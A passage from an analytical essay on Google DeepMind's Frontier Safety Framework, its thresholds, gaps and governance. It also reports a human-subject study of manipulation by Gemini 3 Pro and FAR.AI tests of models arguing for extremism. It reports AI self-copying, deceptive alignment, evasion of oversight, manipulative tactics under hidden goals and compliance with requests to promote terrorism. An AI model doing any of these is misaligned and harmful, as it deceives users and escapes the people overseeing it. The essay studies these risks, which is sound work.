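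Suppose a model would reach a CCL at 60 units of effective compute. The testers would design evaluations that a model passes once it reaches 10 units, a sixth of that amount. Tests at 2 and 12 units would then give a warning well before 60, but tests at 9 and 54 would give one only shortly before. The testers must also predict which easier tasks a model will master on the way to the dangerous ones. Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models, a limitation listed in the May paper, would make that prediction unreliable.

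Evaluators can measure how close a model comes to completing a task that it fails. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) mentions such methods, along with predictions from professional forecasters. In the Gemma 2 tests, for example, Gemma 2 and two Gemini models each failed all ten self-proliferation tasks, and Gemma 2 could not even install a Bitcoin wallet. The testers measured how much information an expert would have to supply for each model to finish. Gemini 1.0 Ultra needed 13,026 bits, Gemma 2 12,462 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 11,046, differences that the pass rates did not show.

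When a model reaches the threshold in an early warning evaluation, the company draws up a response plan that covers security and deployment. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because a thief could strip out its safeguards. These measures range from standard industry controls to generally barring people from accessing the weights at all. Deployment measures limit what users can do with the model. At the second-highest level, a team of attackers must show before launch that the safeguards are strong enough to keep incidents below a set number. The highest level would prevent any access to the dangerous capability, and the company acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to do this.

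If protections are not ready in time, the company would pause deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. That alternative leaves it considerable discretion. Version 1.0 also does not specify which level of protection each CCL requires. One critique is titled *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*. That is harsh for a first version about capabilities that the company believed no current model had, but these gaps partly support it.

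### What the Framework kept from the May paper

Eight of the May paper's authors worked on the Framework. Lewis Ho, Sebastian Farquhar and Dafoe were among those who developed or led it, and the other five were contributors. None of the October paper's authors developed or led the Framework, although Gabriel and Conor Griffin contributed to it.

The Framework keeps the May paper's basic method of testing for dangerous capabilities at intervals and using the results to restrict training and release. It also counts abilities that a model could gain from foreseeable fine-tuning and added tools. Its threshold may be lower, and so more cautious. The May paper's rule of thumb was whether a model's capabilities were *sufficient* for extreme harm, whereas Dragan and colleagues describe a CCL as the minimum a model needs "to play a role" in severe harm.

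The largest omission from Version 1.0 is alignment evaluation, which tests a model's tendency to do harm and which the May paper required before anyone deployed a highly dangerous model. The Framework mentions "misaligned AI" only as a possible future addition and describes the risks in its four domains mainly as misuse. The autonomy CCL, for instance, resembles the May paper's self-proliferation, but the Framework treats that capability as a tool for bad actors. A model at that level would trigger protections against theft and misuse, but no check on whether it might copy itself without being asked.

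Dragan and colleagues present the Framework as a complement to the company's alignment research, which trains models to act in line with human values. But training a model to behave well does not show that it will, which is why the May paper called for alignment tests. Even if a model that could not install a Bitcoin wallet was also unable to escape, the company could have planned these tests in advance, just as it wrote all seven CCLs for capabilities that it thought were still out of reach.

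Version 1.0 also has no CCL for persuasion or deception, although the company had tested Gemini for both. It provides for less outside scrutiny than the May paper, which called for independent audits and for reports to regulators and other developers. In Version 1.0, the company commits only to exploring when to alert authorities and how to involve third parties.

Under the Framework, the company considers users and their circumstances mostly after a model has triggered a warning, when it considers where and how to deploy the model. But the first biosecurity CCL already depends on how much more a non-expert could do with the model than with other means. The most direct way to measure this would be an experiment in which some non-experts work with the model and others without it. Version 1.0 calls for "model evaluations" but does not require such an experiment.

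## 2025 and 2026: later versions of the Framework and manipulation tests on people

Google DeepMind revised the Framework three times in the two years after its launch. Version 2.0, released in February 2025, covered deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate. This began to fill the largest gap in version 1.0, its lack of alignment evaluation. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added a CCL for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025).

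Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. It combined the rules on misaligned models with those on AI research and introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. It has five CCLs and two TCLs, and no longer includes the self-copying CCL from version 1.0.

| Threshold | A model reaches it if it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) TCL | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm |
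| CBRN CCL | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Cyber CCL | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation CCL (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm at a severe scale |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Knows enough about its setting, and can evade basic oversight well enough, that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control |
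| AI research acceleration CCL | "Has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |
| AI research automation CCL | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

### The risk acceptance rule

Under version 3.1 of the Framework, Google DeepMind considers a model acceptable for further development and deployment if it reaches none of the thresholds, because it should then lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to the harms in question. If a model reaches a misuse threshold, an internal body must judge that the *residual risk* (the risk that remains once protections are in place) is acceptable before outsiders get access to the model. If the model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL), the company also writes a safety case.

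This is close to the May 2023 paper's rule of thumb, which also put capabilities first. Version 3.1 gives alignment evaluation a formal role, since a model that reaches the stealth TCL can still pass if the company judges it very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. For that TCL and the two AI research CCLs, the review also covers risky uses inside Google, which the May paper recommended that developers test. But the standard of proof is looser. Version 3.1 requires an "acceptable" level of risk, reached by weighing safety against innovation, while the May paper called for very strong assurance.

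In the October 2023 paper, evaluators always need to study users and society, even when capability tests find little risk. Under version 3.1 of the Framework, such a result usually removes that need, at least for severe risk. This is sensible where harm requires a rare skill, since a model that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon will not gain that ability by having more users. It is harder to defend where harm comes from a modest ability used at large scale. A model might shift each user's opinions only slightly, fall short of the manipulation threshold, and still affect an election if enough voters consult it.

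### Where users and society come in

Some context enters before any threshold. The CBRN levels refer to people with limited resources, and all the misuse levels measure harm against a world without generative AI. Analysts may also draw on outside evaluations and on monitoring of models already in use. Most of the context comes later, however, when the company judges the residual risk of a model that has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind may then consider:

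- how widely it plans to deploy the model, since a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one
- whether other companies' public models are as capable and less well protected
- how often people have tried to misuse such models, and how badly those incidents turned out
- what monitoring after release turns up, which can reopen the assessment

The comparison with other companies' models is the most troubling item. If a rival has released an equally capable model with few protections, Google's model adds little risk, and the company may accept weaker safeguards. The rival could reason the same way about Google. Each release would then appear to add little risk while the total risk stayed high. The company partly acknowledges this problem when it writes that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

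Version 3.1 also treats society's ability to defend itself and adapt as a reason not to recommend stricter security. The company recommends the same security level for manipulation as for cyber and CBRN, above a standard baseline but below what it wants for AI research. It reasons partly that manipulation does its damage more slowly and that "social defenses" against large-scale misuse are viable. It makes a similar argument about cyberattack, citing automated defense and social adaptation. The Framework includes no way of checking these claims about the systemic layer.

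The AI research acceleration CCL departs furthest from model-level testing because it concerns what a model "has been used" to do, which nobody can establish by examining the model alone. The company therefore allows itself to use evidence of its own research progress as well as test results, and it expects any acceleration to come from models built into workflows rather than from a model alone. In the October paper's terms, this is a systemic measurement of a small system, Google's own research operation. The evidence comes late, because the threshold is crossed only once progress has already sped up. The automation CCL, which concerns what a model *can* do, could give an earlier warning.

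The Framework covers only significant or severe harm in these areas. For other risks, version 3.1 refers to Google's wider "AI responsibility and safety practices" and its AI Principles, without listing the practices. The company's 2024 account of Gemini describes some of them, such as content tests, checks before entering new markets, and monitoring of user feedback. No threshold covers lost jobs, declining trust in news or unequal performance across languages. The Framework mentions structural risks, which the May paper had set aside, only as something that AI research capabilities might make worse.

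### Who decides

Google makes most of these judgments. Version 3.1 acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name, and its section on governance is a single paragraph. A model that gets close to a CCL crosses an *alert threshold*, which calls for a response plan. If Google thinks the CCL is still distant and the risk acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. That may be the right response to a badly calibrated test, but outsiders have little way to tell when it is.

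The Framework leaves outside involvement mostly optional. The company will consult external experts "as needed", and it "aims" to inform government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The Framework does not commit the company to publishing test results.

Critics have focused on disclosure. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, which critics called a breach of promises made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. A comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter about Gemini 3 objected that Google had not named its external testers, who could otherwise have confirmed the basic facts. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of eight documents from four companies including Google DeepMind, observes that a company can publish a report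 and still keep the evidence that matters most for a decision internal. These complaints are more about the company's conduct and reporting than the thresholds, but they matter more because the rule relies so heavily on internal judgment.

### Testing manipulation on 10,101 people

The manipulation CCL refers to changes in people's beliefs and behavior, so testing it properly requires people. In March 2026, twelve Google DeepMind researchers published the method behind Gemini 3 Pro's manipulation results, along with new findings, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The last author was Laura Weidinger, who had led the October paper. The March paper defines manipulation as persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. It measures *efficacy*, how far people change their beliefs or behavior, separately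 from *propensity*, how often the model uses manipulative tactics.

They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (3,590 participants in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India). Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In finance, for example, that meant dividing a hypothetical $1,000 between a steady fund and a riskier one. Roughly a third of participants then landed in each of three conditions:

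- **Explicit steering:** a chat with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics
- **Non-explicit steering:** a chat with the same model, which had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and orders not to deceive or invent misinformation
- **Control:** a set of flip cards with one-sided arguments and no AI

Each chat lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and made two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. They chose whether to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or agreeing to consult a financial adviser, and whether to commit part of a bonus. In the health studies, participants could give up bonus money for a trial of a food supplement. The funds, supplements and charities were all fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterward.

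| Subject | Existing belief grew stronger | Belief flipped | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both beat the cards, and explicit steering beat non-explicit | Both beat the cards | No significant difference | Both beat the cards |
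| Health | Non-explicit steering did worse than the cards | Explicit steering beat both other conditions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Akbulut and colleagues express efficacy as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome after a chat with the odds after the cards, so a result can be low because the model is weak or because the cards are persuasive. The health cards, presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its built-in caution about medical topics. In finance, a conversation may simply have helped people engage with technical material.

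Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference, while more than half of those between the United Kingdom and the United States did not. Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment on health and public policy, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. These comparisons pool the conditions and measure how often each outcome occurred, not how much the AI added to the effect of the cards, so some of the gap may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus, regardless of who asks.

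To measure propensity, the researchers used another AI model to search the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet on public policy the explicitly steered model was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behavior. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in participants, so they may have backfired, while disparaging an out-group was correlated with more. These correlations were exploratory and don't establish causation.

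The experiment covers only text conversations between one person and one model, and leaves out mental health, companionship and the use of AI to write propaganda for others to spread. Because causing participants serious harm would be unethical, the stakes were a few dollars at most. Participants may also have changed their minds because of ordinary good arguments, so the researchers call their outcome measure *persuasive* efficacy.

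### The trouble with one score for manipulation

A single manipulation score for Gemini 3 Pro, averaged across tests, would depend on how much weight finance got against health and on which countries the testers chose. Counting manipulative tactics in transcripts would take less work, but on public policy that count more than tripled without a matching change in what people believed or did. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed testing for behavior alone as a shortcut, but the link between tactics and effects is too inconsistent here to support that.

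A defender of thresholds can answer that the Framework needs no average, because its threshold depends on whether a model passes a certain point in *identified* high-stakes contexts. The company could therefore test several contexts and act on the worst result. This is a reasonable way to use evidence about people in a model-level decision, but it works only if the testers have found the worst context, and Gemini 3 Pro's results in one subject were a poor guide to the others. The score would also reflect the subjects, countries and comparison materials that the testers chose, as well as the model. Small effects remain a problem too. Akbulut and colleagues note that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, for which an experiment on individuals can provide only indirect evidence.

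Google DeepMind (2026) says that these evaluations are the foundation of its tests of its models for harmful manipulation. The Framework, which derives mainly from the May paper, has thus come to include the second layer of the October paper.

### Willingness to persuade

The research organization FAR.AI tested whether models would agree to argue for harmful positions. Its earlier work, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, found that many leading models readily complied when asked to promote conspiracy theories or terrorism. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, produced arguments for joining ISIS. In February 2026, the group tested newer models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models now had near-zero compliance on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with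 almost any persuasion request, even without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards).

The test records only attempts, so it cannot show whether Gemini 3 Pro would succeed in radicalizing anyone. It also differs from the propensity measure in the Google DeepMind study, which counts tactics after the model has accepted a persuasive task. A low rate of attempts would not show that a model is unpersuasive, because a model that refuses nearly every request could still be very persuasive once someone got past the refusals.

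Both results matter to a terrorist recruiter, who needs a model that is willing and effective. Under the risk acceptance rule, efficacy helps determine whether a model reaches the manipulation CCL. Refusals are a protection, and the Framework requires the company to assess protections only for a model that has reached a threshold. A model below the CCL could therefore argue for terrorism on request and still be acceptable under the Framework, in which case only Google's ordinary content policies would apply.

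### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google now publishes safety reports organized around the Framework. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers CBRN, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cyberattack but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published documents.

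Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is much longer. It assesses Argon against the CCLs in all three misuse domains and describes independent external testing in each. Manipulation gets about eleven pages of CCL assessment, compared with five for CBRN and two for cybersecurity. But the chapter on misuse safeguards covers only cyber and CBRN misuse and has no section on manipulation, the area where FAR.AI had found Gemini 3 Pro very compliant.

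The report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but humans remain involved. These findings come closer to the systemic layer than a benchmark score would because they describe what happens when an organization uses AI, but they cover only one company's laboratories. The Framework doesn't require a study of Argon's effect on public debate or employment, which would be a much larger undertaking.

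On 30 September 2026, Google said it would withhold Argon from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Cybersecurity defenders got the model first, Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

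The company repeated the pattern with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. It announced the model on 28 October and gave selected partners access first, through Google's Fairwind Program. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced the general release on 10 November. O’Shei (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*, attributes the delay to the model's dual use. The surest way to confirm a security flaw is to exploit it, so a model that is good at repairing software is also good at attacking it. Carbon scored 71.0% on a test of automated patching and 54.8% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting flaws.

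Here a concern about capability led Google to change who could use a model, and Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to influence release decisions in this way. The October paper also included staged release as one way to get early evidence about a system in use. The restricted stage lasted thirteen days for both models. That gives defenders a head start on patching their software, but it is far too short to reveal the slow effects on users and society that Weidinger and colleagues had in mind.
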